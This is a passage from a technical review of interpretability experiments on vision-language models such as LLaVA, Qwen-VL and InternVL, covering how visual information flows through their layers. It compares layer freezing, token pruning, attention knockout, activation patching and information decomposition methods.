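| 0 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| 8 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 74.5 |
| 16 | 61.0 | 64.9 | 72.8 |
| 19 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 71.3 |
| 24 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 64.2 |

Freezing 19 layers hardly affected short answers, whereas Jha and Kim lost almost five points on MMBench by skipping only the feed-forward computation in 12 layers. The 19 layers were chosen by their effect on the output and the 12 by cosine similarity, which supports Yuan and colleagues' argument that similarity is the worse guide for choosing layers.

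Access to visual states in later layers matters more than changes to those states. For comparison, the group tested an existing method that removes all visual tokens after layer 16 (relative depth 0.5). This lowered the GQA score by 6.8 points to 55.1, while freezing 19 layers lowered it by only 1.0. But on MMBench, removal made almost no difference.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether late changes to visual tokens matter by mixing states from different layers. They took text states from layer b and visual states from an earlier layer a, then ran the model from layer b onwards. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the resulting captions were nearly identical in meaning to the originals, however far apart the two layers were. When they instead combined earlier text states with later visual states, the captions got steadily worse as the gap grew. LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B gave similar results on both captioning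 and question answering.

The swap test is easier to pass than it first appears. In a 28-layer model, a gap of 20 layers is possible only if the text states come from layer 20 or later. By then, the text positions have attended to normally processed visual states in many layers, and the swapped-in earlier states could do harm only in the few layers that remain. The comparison with text is also uneven, because replacing the text states discards any image information they had collected and the partly computed answer at the last position.

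### What the dual-path design tests

Liu and Wu built a model that never applies most of the late layers to visual tokens. To decide where to separate image and text, they used the logit lens to compare the words favoured at each layer with those favoured at the end. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual positions passed the halfway point at layer 22 of 32 (0.69) and text positions at layer 23. In the 13B model, visual positions passed it at layer 33 of 40 (0.82) and text at layer 26. (Their layer numbers start from 0.)

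At visual token positions, these transitions are weak evidence of when the content is ready to use, because training applies no loss to the model's final predictions there.

Their dual-path version of the 7B model works in four steps:

1. Image and text pass together through the first 18 layers, which keep their original weights.
2. One new, trainable layer processes the visual states. Its 202 million weights are about 3% of the model's size.
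3. The next 13 layers process only the text.
4. The last layer receives the new visual states and the text, and text positions can attend to both.

Without the last step, the new layer's output could not affect the answer, so training on the loss could not improve the layer's weights.

A second version uses the same new layer but places its output at the visual positions in every later layer. Text can therefore attend to the image throughout, but each later layer receives the same visual states. Both versions had an extra round of training on LLaVA's instruction data using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights. The fairest comparison is an ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same extra training.

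| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | MMBench (English) | MMBench (Chinese) | ScienceQA | SEED-Bench | BLINK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 64.1 | 38.5 | 65.7 |
| Extra training, ordinary layers | 84.5 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 64.0 | 65.5 | 40.6 | 66.4 |
| Same visual states in every late layer | 85.0 | 74.2 | 71.5 | 63.5 | 65.2 | 39.7 | 66.5 |
| Visual states only in the last layer | 85.5 | 73.8 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 38.6 | 66.3 |

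On average, the three retrained models score almost the same. On these tests, one trained layer can replace all the changes that 14 late layers would normally make to the visual states. Removing access to the image in 13 of those layers lowered scores only slightly more, although the score on BLINK, which includes questions that compare several images, was about a point lower than when the image stayed available.

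This result doesn't fully support the title's claim that late fusion is enough. Text positions can attend to the image as usual in the first 18 layers, and they may receive much of the information needed for the answer there. The benchmarks also require only yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.

The split didn't have to match the logit lens transition. In the 13B model, splits at layers 20, 24, 28 and 34 gave averages within 0.3 points of each other, even though the earliest split was 13 layers before the transition. In the 7B model, moving the split from layer 18 to 24 made almost no difference, but moving it to layer 12 lowered the average by a point and the POPE score by about 3.5 points.

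Fan and colleagues tested the early layers by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B so that visual tokens entered after the first layer. Entering at layer 5 raised the model's average score from 52.7 to 53.3, while entering at layer 10 lowered it to 51.3. Together with Yuan and colleagues' measurements, these results suggest that the most useful changes to visual states in this model happen roughly between layers 5 and 18 (relative depths 0.16 to 0.56).

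### Captions need the image for longer than short answers do

The losses in the table of frozen layers seem to depend on the task. With 24 layers frozen, the caption score fell by 14%, compared with 6% on GQA and 5% on MMBench. Ghosh and colleagues studied this difference by deleting every visual token after a given layer and repeating the test at each depth. They asked for three kinds of output about the same images: the letter of a multiple-choice answer, the letter with the full answer, and a caption.

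Single-letter answers were the most robust, and their accuracy declined smoothly as the visual tokens were cut at earlier layers. Early cuts were much more harmful when the model gave the letter with the full answer, and they made captions much less similar to the reference. Captions approached normal quality only when the visual tokens stayed until the later layers. LLaVA's performance recovered the most as the cut moved deeper, and InternVL's the least.

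Ghosh and colleagues explain this by the number of decisions the model has to make. It can pick a multiple-choice letter from a rough impression of the image, but each new word of a caption may require different visual details. Scoring also matters, because one wrong word can make a full answer count as wrong, while a model guessing among four letters is still right a quarter of the time.

Deleting visual tokens from a model trained with them may also disrupt it in ways unrelated to lost information. To see how much of the damage was reversible, the group used LoRA to retrain LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B after the cut, with the full model's outputs as training targets. On Flickr8K, a set of captioned photographs, retraining restored most of the lost quality at most cut depths, and nearly all of it when the cut was late. On ChartQA, where models answered questions about charts without a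 list of options, retraining helped much less, and some loss remained after early cuts.

For captions, much of the necessary information had probably reached the text positions, or could reach them, before the cut, and the retrained models learned to collect or use it differently. But retraining also teaches the usual wording of captions, which could raise the similarity score even if the model doesn't use the image. Retraining on blank images would measure that effect. ChartQA requires exact numbers and labels, so learning the usual wording improves its score little, which may partly explain why it recovered less.

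Written reasoning didn't compensate for the missing image either. On M3CoT, a set of multi-step questions, the same two models wrote a summary, a caption and a chain of reasoning before their conclusion. Early cuts damaged the caption most, the reasoning less and the summary least. After severe cuts, models that answered directly were right more often than models that reasoned first. The final answer sometimes stayed correct even when the explanation got worse, so measuring only final-answer accuracy can miss a loss of visual detail.

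The type of task matters as well as output length. Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with attention between visual tokens switched off inside the language model. Its score on general question answering stayed at 58.7, but its score on RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate the object a phrase describes, fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Switching off the feed-forward computation for visual tokens lowered the RefCOCO score only to 50.6. Finding "the dog on the left" requires comparing positions across the picture, and the image encoder evidently doesn't finish that comparison before the language model receives the visual tokens.

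### Why attention weight is not use

Another common argument that late visual processing is unnecessary is that output tokens attend little to image tokens in later layers. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 1,000 image-text pairs. Image tokens made up 64% of the input. An average image token received half as much attention as an average token of the system prompt, the fixed message at the start, in the first two layers, and 0.21% as much in the other 30. In those 30 layers, the system prompt received 85% of all attention, although it contains nothing about the image.

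Chen and colleagues used this to build FastV, which ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive and deletes the lowest-ranked ones. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, deleting half of the visual tokens after layer 2 of 40 (relative depth 0.05) did not change average performance on the tasks they tested. When Yuan and colleagues ran FastV on the 7B model, its GQA score fell from 61.9 to 60.2.

Liu and Wu found a similar decline in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of attention from text to the image fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.07 by layer 4, and was about 0.04 from layer 18 onwards. These figures are averages over 32 heads, so a low value is compatible with a few heads relying heavily on the image. If one head gave all its attention to the image and the other 31 gave almost none, the average would be about 0.03. In the last layer of the ordinary 13B model, the average was 0.22, but the highest share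 for a single head was about 0.80.

High attention can be just as misleading. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, studied the visual sink tokens, which attract attention whatever word the model is processing. They usually lie in the background. The researchers found that such tokens have extreme values in the same few dimensions as the marker that begins every text, which is a well-known sink in language models. They identify them with

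φ(x) = max over d in D_sink of |x_d| / √((1/D) Σ x_j²)

where D is the length of the state and D_sink contains the special dimensions, numbers 1,415 and 2,533 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. With 4,096 dimensions, this means that a single number accounts for at least 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the state's squared length.

When Kang and colleagues stopped text positions from attending to the visual sinks, performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens lowered it significantly. A sink can receive a high attention weight and still contribute little because attention multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, which may be short. For example, a weight of 0.3 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.03, while a weight of 0.02 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.1.

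The attention on sinks may still serve a purpose. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a sink can absorb attention when the head has nothing useful to add. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the sinks' attention to other visual tokens, but only in heads that already focused on relevant parts of the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA score from 62.0 to 63.5. When they did the same in all heads, the model could no longer produce usable answers.

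Jha and Kim rank tokens by how much they actually add to the residual stream:

C_i = ‖Σ_h A_(i,h) x_i W_(V,h) W_(O,h)‖

Here A_(i,h) is the attention that head h gives to visual token i, and the two matrices turn the token's state into the head's contribution. With this measure, they divide visual sinks into "probability dumps", which add almost nothing, and "structural anchors", which add a lot. They report that removing the anchors makes the model's representations collapse, which is difficult to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' blocking experiment. Fan and colleagues also deleted LLaVA's visual sinks at the input and found no loss on average, because attention moved to sinks in the system prompt. Perhaps other tokens can replace an anchor that is missing from the start, but not one that is removed partway through the model.

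Jha and Kim also compared the two rankings by keeping only a quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens after a given layer:

| Tokens kept | VQAv2, after layer 5 (0.16) | TextVQA, after layer 5 | TextVQA, after layer 16 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76.6 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Evenly spaced quarter | 72.8 | 33.0 | 37.9 |
| Quarter with the most attention | 72.1 | 42.6 | 47.4 |
| Quarter with the largest contribution | 74.8 | 46.7 | 48.4 |

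On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, choosing which visual tokens to keep by attention after layer 5 was slightly worse than keeping evenly spaced ones. Choosing by contribution worked better in every column. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, keeping only evenly spaced tokens after layer 16 still lowered the score by almost 11 points, although Jha and Kim conclude that deleting tokens in late layers is safe with any method. For these questions, the model was still using particular visual tokens in the second half of its layers, even though they received little attention on average.

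## Removing tokens and blocking attention to trace visual information

Deleting visual tokens in bulk shows how much of the image a model can do without. Researchers make narrower changes to find which tokens carry information about a particular object and how that information reaches the answer. They either replace only the tokens over the object, or keep those tokens and block other tokens from attending to them.

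### How the two interventions work

Mean ablation replaces chosen visual tokens with an average token before the language model processes them. For a set S of positions, Neo and colleagues use

e′_i = ē if i is in S, otherwise e′_i = e_i

where e_i is the projector's output for patch i and ē is the average visual token over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose an average token to keep the replacement's norm typical of visual tokens. If a model stops mentioning the dog after this change, the replaced tokens carried something it needed. The change happens at the input and affects every layer, so ablation can locate information in the picture but not at a particular depth in the model.

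Attention knockout can test layers and routes. It applies the −∞ entry in the attention mask to whole sets of positions:

M^l_{t,s} = −∞ for every t in T, s in S and l in W

S contains the source positions, T contains the positions that can no longer attend to them, and W contains the layers where the block applies. A test of whether the last position receives information about the dog directly from the dog's patches in the middle layers would use those patches as S, the last position as T, and layers 11 to 20 as W.

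Blocking attention in a single layer usually has a small effect because neighbouring layers can collect the same information, so researchers tend to block several layers at once. This makes the effect larger but harder to trace to a particular layer. If blocking a nine-layer window centred on layer 10 reduces performance, any layer from 6 to 14 could be responsible. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, blocked much wider ranges, many of which run from a chosen layer to the end of the model.

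| Study | Main model | Layers blocked | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers | Windows of about 10, or all | Share of accuracy kept |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B, 40 layers | Windows of 9 | Change in the probability of the right answer |
| Kaduri and colleagues | InternVL2-76B, 80 layers | From a chosen layer onwards, all, or all except 20–40 | Objects that the old and new descriptions share |

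### Object information stays near the object's patches

Neo and colleagues began with COCO photographs that contained a single small object of the target class and few other objects. They made a second version of each photograph with noise over the object, and kept the 4,318 images where the model named the object in the original but not in the covered version. This filter removes cases where the model would guess the object from its surroundings, such as a keyboard from a desk, but it probably also makes the results overstate how local object information is in general.

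The group then replaced different sets of visual tokens and gave the model two tasks: describing the image and answering whether the object was there. In a third task, they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?" about 100 hand-picked photographs and started the model's answer with "It is a". The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's correct responses that became wrong after the replacement. The token counts are averages for the first two tasks.

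| Tokens replaced | Description | Yes-or-no answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's own patches (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent patches (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and patches up to two away (60) | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| The 40 that a gradient method ranked highest | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 random tokens | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 250 random tokens | 24% | 0% | 17% |
| High-norm tokens (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

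The first two columns seem to be based on far fewer than 4,318 images. Every percentage for chosen tokens matches a whole number of images out of 39 (72% is 28/39), and those for random tokens fit a total of 41. With 28 failures in 39 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 83%. Random tokens broke one description in 41, so the difference is still far too large to be chance. The percentages for LLaVA-Phi, a similar model with a smaller language model, vary in much smaller steps, which suggests a sample of several hundred images. Replacing the object and adjacent patches in LLaVA-Phi broke 83% of descriptions and 86% of yes-or-no answers.

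The tokens bordering an object often held enough information to name it, since replacing only the object's own tokens removed it from just a third of the descriptions. CLIP would produce this pattern because it mixes information between patches. Including a border one patch wide around an object of 3×4 patches increases the number of replaced tokens from 12 to 30. Some information probably spread beyond the border, because LLaVA-1.5 still mentioned 28% of objects after both their own tokens and the border tokens were replaced, but never named an object when noise covered its pixels.

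The random control replaces scattered tokens, whereas the object's tokens form one block. A block of 33 identical tokens might disturb the model wherever it is in the image, so replacing a block of background tokens of the same shape would be a fairer comparison.

This local pattern seems to contradict the low localisation score for CLIP in Kravets and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 2 2B. That score measures where an object's strongest feature peaks, while ablation tests which tokens the answer depends on. The two results could differ if the peaks fall on high-norm tokens in the background. But replacing LLaVA's high-norm tokens did almost no harm, so the model could answer without any object information they held.

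The score counts a peak one patch outside the box as a complete miss, even though the ablations show that those patches often carry information about the object. The score also varied between language models, so it may not carry over to LLaVA.

### Cutting the direct route from the object to the answer

To find out how object information leaves the patches, Neo and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to them while the model answered the 100 short-answer questions. A value of 1.00 means that blocking this attention had no effect on accuracy.

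| Last position can't attend to | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent patches | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Object and patches up to two away | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| All visual tokens except object and adjacent patches | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

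The largest effect of a single window came in layers 15 to 24 (relative depth 0.47 to 0.75), where the model kept 82% of its accuracy with the one-patch border and 80% with the wider one, a difference of about two questions. The group concludes that the model extracts object information directly from the visual tokens in the middle to late layers. LLaVA-Phi gave a similar result. In the first ten layers, only the rest of the image mattered, which the group interprets as the model taking in context.

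In the same table, blocking the last position's attention to the tokens for the object and adjacent patches in every layer broke only about 33% of the answers. Replacing those tokens at the input broke 87% of the answers to the same questions. For many questions, then, the information could reach the last position through other positions, and the words of the question are the obvious candidates.

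### Two transfers into the question

Zhang and colleagues found that the question was the main route. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of GQA question, about 5,500 in total. Some offer a choice, such as "Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door?" Others ask about relative position, what two objects have in common, whether certain objects are present, or where in the image something is. The group used only questions that the model answered correctly, and measured

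change = 100 × (p_blocked − p_normal) / p_normal

where p is the probability of the right answer. A change of −60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers became wrong. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.36, the right answer may still be the most likely one.

These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, with layers numbered from 0:

| Link blocked | Where the effect was largest | Fall in probability |
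|---|---|---|
| Image to question, first drop | Layers 0–4 of 40 (up to 0.1) | About 60% on average |
| Image to question, second drop | Around layer 10 (0.25) | About 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30%, for choices between attributes |
| Image to last position | No clear peak | Almost none, except slightly for "where in the image" questions |

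To find out what moves in each transfer, the researchers separated the patches inside the boxes around objects mentioned in the question from all the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, while blocking the objects' patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question positions first take in general information about the whole image and then specific information about the relevant objects. The combined result then moves to the last position.

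In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues assign these steps to lower, middle and higher layers, but they measured the second transfer only a quarter of the way through the model and the third around the middle. Logit lens results at the last position support this timing. The probability of the lowercase answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, and the capitalised form replaced it in later layers.

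The two transfers appeared with windows of different sizes but merged as the windows grew. In supplementary tests, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the few high-norm patches also made no difference. The first drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A LLaVA model built on Llama 3 showed only one drop, although separating object patches from other patches still revealed a change of emphasis between layers.

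Blocking parts of the question separately showed that, when the question offered two attributes or categories, the second transfer moved much more image information to the correct option than to the wrong one. The last position then relied mainly on the options. In questions about relative position, where the options come in the middle of the sentence, the image information went mostly to the question's other words.

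Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, found something similar with video. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B 16 frames from each video and two Italian sentences that differed in one detail. They then blocked attention in all layers from different parts of the prompt to the frames. Visual information entered mainly at the two sentences, especially at their nouns.

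A text-only comparison suggests that language models don't always rely on the indirect route for information that comes before a question. Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with detailed captions and gave them to Vicuna-13B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-13B. Information again moved from the question to the last position in the middle layers. But information also moved directly from the captions to the last position in the lower layers, which hardly happened with the image.

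### Longer descriptions need both routes

A one-word answer needs only a little of the image. Kaduri and colleagues asked models to describe 80 COCO photographs instead, and compared the objects in the description before and after a knockout. GPT-4 listed the objects in both descriptions and matched them. Its judgements about whether a text mentioned an object agreed with those of human raters in about 96% of cases. The score was

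F1 = 2 × shared / (2 × shared + invented + missing)

A description that included three of the original objects, added three others and omitted six would score 6/15, or 0.4. Even harmless changes lowered the score to about 0.8, because matching objects between two texts is ambiguous.

In InternVL2-76B, blocking the generated words from attending to the image in all layers gave an average of 0.4. The model still named the main objects but omitted details. For one photograph, it mentioned the cat and the sink but not the tap or the toothpaste. Information about the image could reach the generated words only through the words "describe the image", so the states at those positions must have contained a rough account of it.

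Kaduri and colleagues also tested what these states contain by having the model answer yes-or-no questions from them without the image, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 74% on scene type and 70% on celebrities, but 57% on whether an object was present and 47% on counting. When the model could also attend to the 5% of image tokens that had received the most attention, its average over ten tasks rose from 61% to 81%, compared with 85% for the normal model. The model seems to get the gist of the image from the states at the prompt and the rest from the image tokens.

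The opposite block was more destructive, with a score of zero when the generated words could attend to the image but the prompt's words couldn't. The researchers conclude that the prompt positions are essential because they hold a compressed description of the image. But InternVL2 often refused the task, and in one case wrote that "I don't have access to visual content", which suggests another possibility. Perhaps the model could have collected the objects from the image tokens but didn't, because the states at the prompt no longer indicated that there was an image to describe.

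The timing of the transfer was clearer. Allowing attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40 of 80 (relative depth 0.25 to 0.5) gave scores of 0.75 to 0.81, about as high as the measure allows. For details that InternVL2 lost without direct access to the image, attention peaked within 40 pixels of the object in 73% of cases in layers 30 to 40, compared with 10% in the first ten layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most of the transfer took place in layers 4 to 20 of 32 (0.13 to 0.63).

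### Whether the last visual tokens hold a summary

In an earlier version of the idea that language models compress an image before using it, the summary sits inside the visual positions. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied questions that combine an image with factual knowledge, such as which city "this building" is in. They measured how much each visual token contributed, through attention, to the last word of the phrase that refers to the image. In LLaVA-7B, the largest contributions came in the first attention layer, from tokens 540 to 576, which occupy half of row 23 and all of row 24 in the image grid.

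Basu and colleagues hypothesised that these tokens summarise the information relevant to the question. Neo and colleagues tested this by stopping the last row of visual tokens from attending to all the other visual tokens. Accuracy on their 100 questions didn't change, whether they blocked attention in a window of layers or in every layer. LLaVA-1.5 therefore doesn't need to collect a summary in the last row, at least for naming objects.

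The architecture makes the original hypothesis, that the last visual tokens hold a summary of the image, unlikely. LLaVA's causal mask prevents visual tokens from using the question, so they can't select information relevant to it. The first attention layer also works directly on the projector's output, before any visual token has received information from another inside the language model. Any summary in the last tokens at that point would have to come from CLIP, and there is no evident reason CLIP would put it in the tokens for the bottom of the image. The last tokens may contribute most because they are closest to the question.

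The knockout doesn't rule out a summary from CLIP, because it blocks only attention within the language model. It also covers only 24 of the 37 tokens, and naming an object is a different task from recalling a fact about it. Replacing all 37 with average tokens in the factual questions would test this more directly.

Basu and colleagues also found that the phrase referring to the image contributed most to the last position in layers 16 and 17 of 32, with a contribution of about 0.5. This result fits the later knockouts better, as it matches the transfer from the question to the last position that Zhang and colleagues found in the middle layers.

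They also tried to find where the model retrieves the fact. They replaced "this building" with a phrase such as "Taj Mahal", so the question no longer depended on the image. Then they copied the outputs of individual layers from the original run into the altered one and measured how far the original answer recovered. Feed-forward layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect in LLaVA, compared with layers 4 to 7 in the text-only model. They conclude that LLaVA retrieves information earlier. But because they changed the words of the question, copying early outputs may partly just restore those words, so the result doesn't show that those layers contain the visual content.

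### Direct and indirect routes depend on the task

Neo and colleagues, who emphasise the direct route, asked the model to name an object without giving it any options. Zhang and colleagues, who emphasise the route through the question, mostly asked it to compare, to locate, or to choose between words in the question. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether this difference in questions explains the disagreement.

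Their main method doesn't block anything. They ran a model on two images with the same question but different answers, then copied the states at the question's words from the second run into the first, in all layers. The image tokens now came from one picture and the question states from the other. If the answer followed the copied states, the model was relying on the question positions. If it followed the image tokens, it was using the direct route. For comparison, they also blocked attention in all layers. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on photographs:

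| Task | Answers that follow the copied question states | Accuracy change when the last position can't attend to the image | Accuracy change when the question can't attend to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 |
| Position relative to another object | 91% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position in the image | 90% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

Visual information took the direct route when the model named objects and went through the question when it judged relative position. These results agree with those of both earlier groups. However, when the image contained only one coloured shape, the model found its position by the direct route. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in an ordinary photograph the model first has to identify which object the question refers to.

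Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted the route for naming towards the question positions, but rewording the question without adding options made no difference. Four of Zhang and colleagues' six question types either offered options or asked for a yes or no, which may be one reason they found so little direct transfer.

Some disagreement remains. With the direct route blocked in every layer, LLaVA-1.5 lost a third of its accuracy in Neo and colleagues' experiments, but LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only half a point when Salazar and colleagues asked it to name single shapes. The question tokens may carry less information about a small object in a cluttered photograph than about a lone shape, but nobody has tested both kinds of image in this model with the same prompt and the same attention blocked.

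The indirect route also appears with sound and video. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports large drops when the question can't attend to either in the middle layers. Blocking attention from the last position instead had almost no effect.

The length of the answer also affects whether the model needs to attend to the image while answering. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count objects. When the model gave only a number, blocking attention from the answer positions to the image did not reduce accuracy, as long as the question could attend to the image. The same block did reduce accuracy when the model reasoned step by step. About two-thirds of that loss remained if the block began after 32 tokens of the answer, and little remained if it began after 64.

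The difference depended partly on what the model had already written or could find in the prompt. The loss disappeared when the researchers supplied a description that included the colours needed for the count, but not when they supplied a similar description without the colours. This fits Kaduri and colleagues' finding that the prompt holds the gist of the image, while the model has to get details from the image tokens when it needs them.

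### How a knockout can mislead

A model may normally use a link even if blocking it has no effect. Suppose an object's name reaches the last position both directly and through the question, and either route is enough. Blocking one route at a time would change nothing, but blocking both would remove the answer. In text models, researchers call parts that take over in this way backup circuits.

Qwen3-VL is a real example. In the copying test, it followed the image tokens in 97% of naming questions, but its accuracy didn't fall when the last position could no longer attend to them. Salazar and colleagues traced the replacement information to the question positions. When they gave the model an image of random noise and copied in the question states from a run with the real photograph, it named the right object 82% of the time. The question positions therefore already held the object's identity,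 even though the model normally relied on the image tokens for it.

A large drop can mislead too, because the model wasn't trained with attention blocked. Liu and Wu found that text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B attend mostly to the image in the first layer, so blocking attention there shifts much of it to other tokens and could disturb the question tokens' hidden states regardless of what the image shows. The first drop in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may partly reflect this disturbance. Their finding that the other patches mattered more than the object's patches doesn't settle whether it does, because the other patches are usually more numerous and blocking them probably diverts more attention.

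Blocking attention and copying in states from another run can point to different conclusions, as they did for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the question from attending to the image, accuracy fell to within about four points of the no-image score on all ten of their datasets. On naming shapes, it fell from 100% to 24.5%, exactly the no-image score. But when they copied in question states from a run with a different shape, the model mostly kept naming the shape in its image tokens, even though the drop from blocking attention would normally suggest that the shape's name travels through the question. Perhaps the question positions must attend to some image before the last position can use the visual tokens properly, but which shape that image contains matters much less.

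## At which layers the answer comes to depend on the image

Knockouts test the routes by which visual information can reach the last position. Other experiments measure the layer at which the last position's state, or the prediction decoded from it, begins to depend on the image. Their results range from the middle of the model to the final layer, partly because they use different definitions of dependence.

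### The last position with and without the image

A direct test is to run the same question twice, once without the image, and compare the two states at the last position. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, did this at every layer, using

D_l = average of 1 − cos(z_l, z′_l)

where z_l is the last position's state after layer l with the image and z′_l is its state without it. They split the questions by whether removing the image changed the model's answer. In the early layers, the distance was about the same for both groups. It then grew faster for questions whose answer changed, starting at layers 18–20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (relative depth 0.64–0.71) and layers 20–22 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B (0.59–0.65). The starting point was similar on all three test sets.

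Two runs that give different answers must be in different states by the end, because the final state determines the answer. The layer where they start to separate is more informative, although Long and colleagues chose it by hand for each model. In Qwen, the distance between the runs after this layer had a correlation of 0.72 with correct answers on a visual reasoning test, compared with 0.15 before it. In Gemma, the correlation was already 0.47 in the earlier layers, so the image's effect there was also related to whether the answer was correct.

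### Dividing a prediction between image and text

A distance cannot show whether the image determines the answer alone or only in combination with the question. Partial information decomposition (PID) separates these cases. It builds on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Settling a choice between two equally likely answers takes one bit. If V is the image, L the text and Y the answer, PID divides the total into four parts:

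I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

Redundancy, R, is information that the image and the text each provide on their own. U_V is information available only from the image, and U_L is information available only from the text. Synergy, S, is information available only from the two together.

Suppose half the photographs in a test show a black dog with a white cat, and the other half show a white dog with a black cat. Half the questions ask for the dog's colour and half for the cat's, in every combination. Someone with only the photograph or only the question has to guess, so each provides 0 bits. Someone with both always knows the answer, so there is 1 bit of synergy. Changing the test moves that bit:

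| Test | R | U_V | U_L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either photograph, either question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either photograph, always the dog's colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a correct caption in the prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The caption and question, with a blank image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In real data, researchers can estimate the total, the information from the image alone (R + U_V) and the information from the text alone (R + U_L). That gives three equations for four unknowns, so they need another definition. A simple rule sets R to the smaller of the two single-source values. A more careful one considers every distribution Q that preserves the relation between each source and the answer but may change how the sources combine:

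S = I(V, L; Y) − min over Q of I_Q(V, L; Y)

In the dog-and-cat test, choosing the answer by coin flip preserves both relations and makes the minimum 0, so the synergy is again 1 bit.

### Estimates from the states at image and question positions

Wu and colleagues applied PID to LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using six types of GQA question with at least 900 correctly answered examples each. Their two sources change from layer to layer. One is the average state at the visual positions, and the other is the average state at the question positions. They reduced both to the directions that hold 95% of the variance, then trained an invertible network to give the data a bell-shaped distribution. With data in that form, mutual information follows from the correlation ρ:

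I(A; B) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

They defined redundancy by the simple rule and found three phases:

| Layers (of 32) | Relative depth | Vision-unique information | Language-unique information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0–0.31 | Starts near its peak and falls quickly | Rises slightly |
| 10–20 | 0.31–0.63 | Falls more slowly | Levels off or dips, usually around layer 13 |
| 20–32 | 0.63–1 | Reaches its minimum | Rises sharply |

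At the final layer of LLaVA-1.5, language-unique information made up about 82% of the total. Synergy was below 2% according to the paper's abstract, but its results table implies about 6%. LLaVA-1.6 showed nearly the same pattern, with the late rise starting at layer 18 instead of 19. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into language early and then produces its answer in language, a process they call modal transduction.

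The dog-and-cat test shows how such a translation could appear in these numbers. LLaVA's visual states can't depend on the question, so they never contain the answer on their own. Once the question positions have collected the right animal's colour, they contain the answer without help from the image positions. The bit that began as synergy then counts as language-unique. If the model only copied visual content to the question positions, the original would remain in the image positions, because attention doesn't remove it. The content would then be available from both sources and count as redundancy, which was close to zero in four of the six question types.

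To test the translation account, the group blocked the question's attention to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that this would raise vision-unique information, synergy and the total. All three rose for two of the six question types, those about relative position and those that combine statements about several objects. All three fell for questions comparing objects' attributes.

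The knockout also raises a larger problem for the idea that much of the language-unique information is translated visual evidence. With this attention blocked, the question states can't contain anything from the picture, so language-unique information should have fallen sharply if that idea were right. Instead, it changed by between −3.3% and +9.5%. Wu and colleagues interpret the increases as compensation, but the blocked question states had no visual evidence to compensate with. Most of what the method calls language-unique therefore seems to come from the text itself.

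Answer options in the question could explain part of the language-unique information. If a test has 1,024 equally likely answers and each question names two of them, the question alone reduces the uncertainty from 10 bits to 1. Language-unique information would then be 90% of the total, even if choosing between the two options always required the picture.

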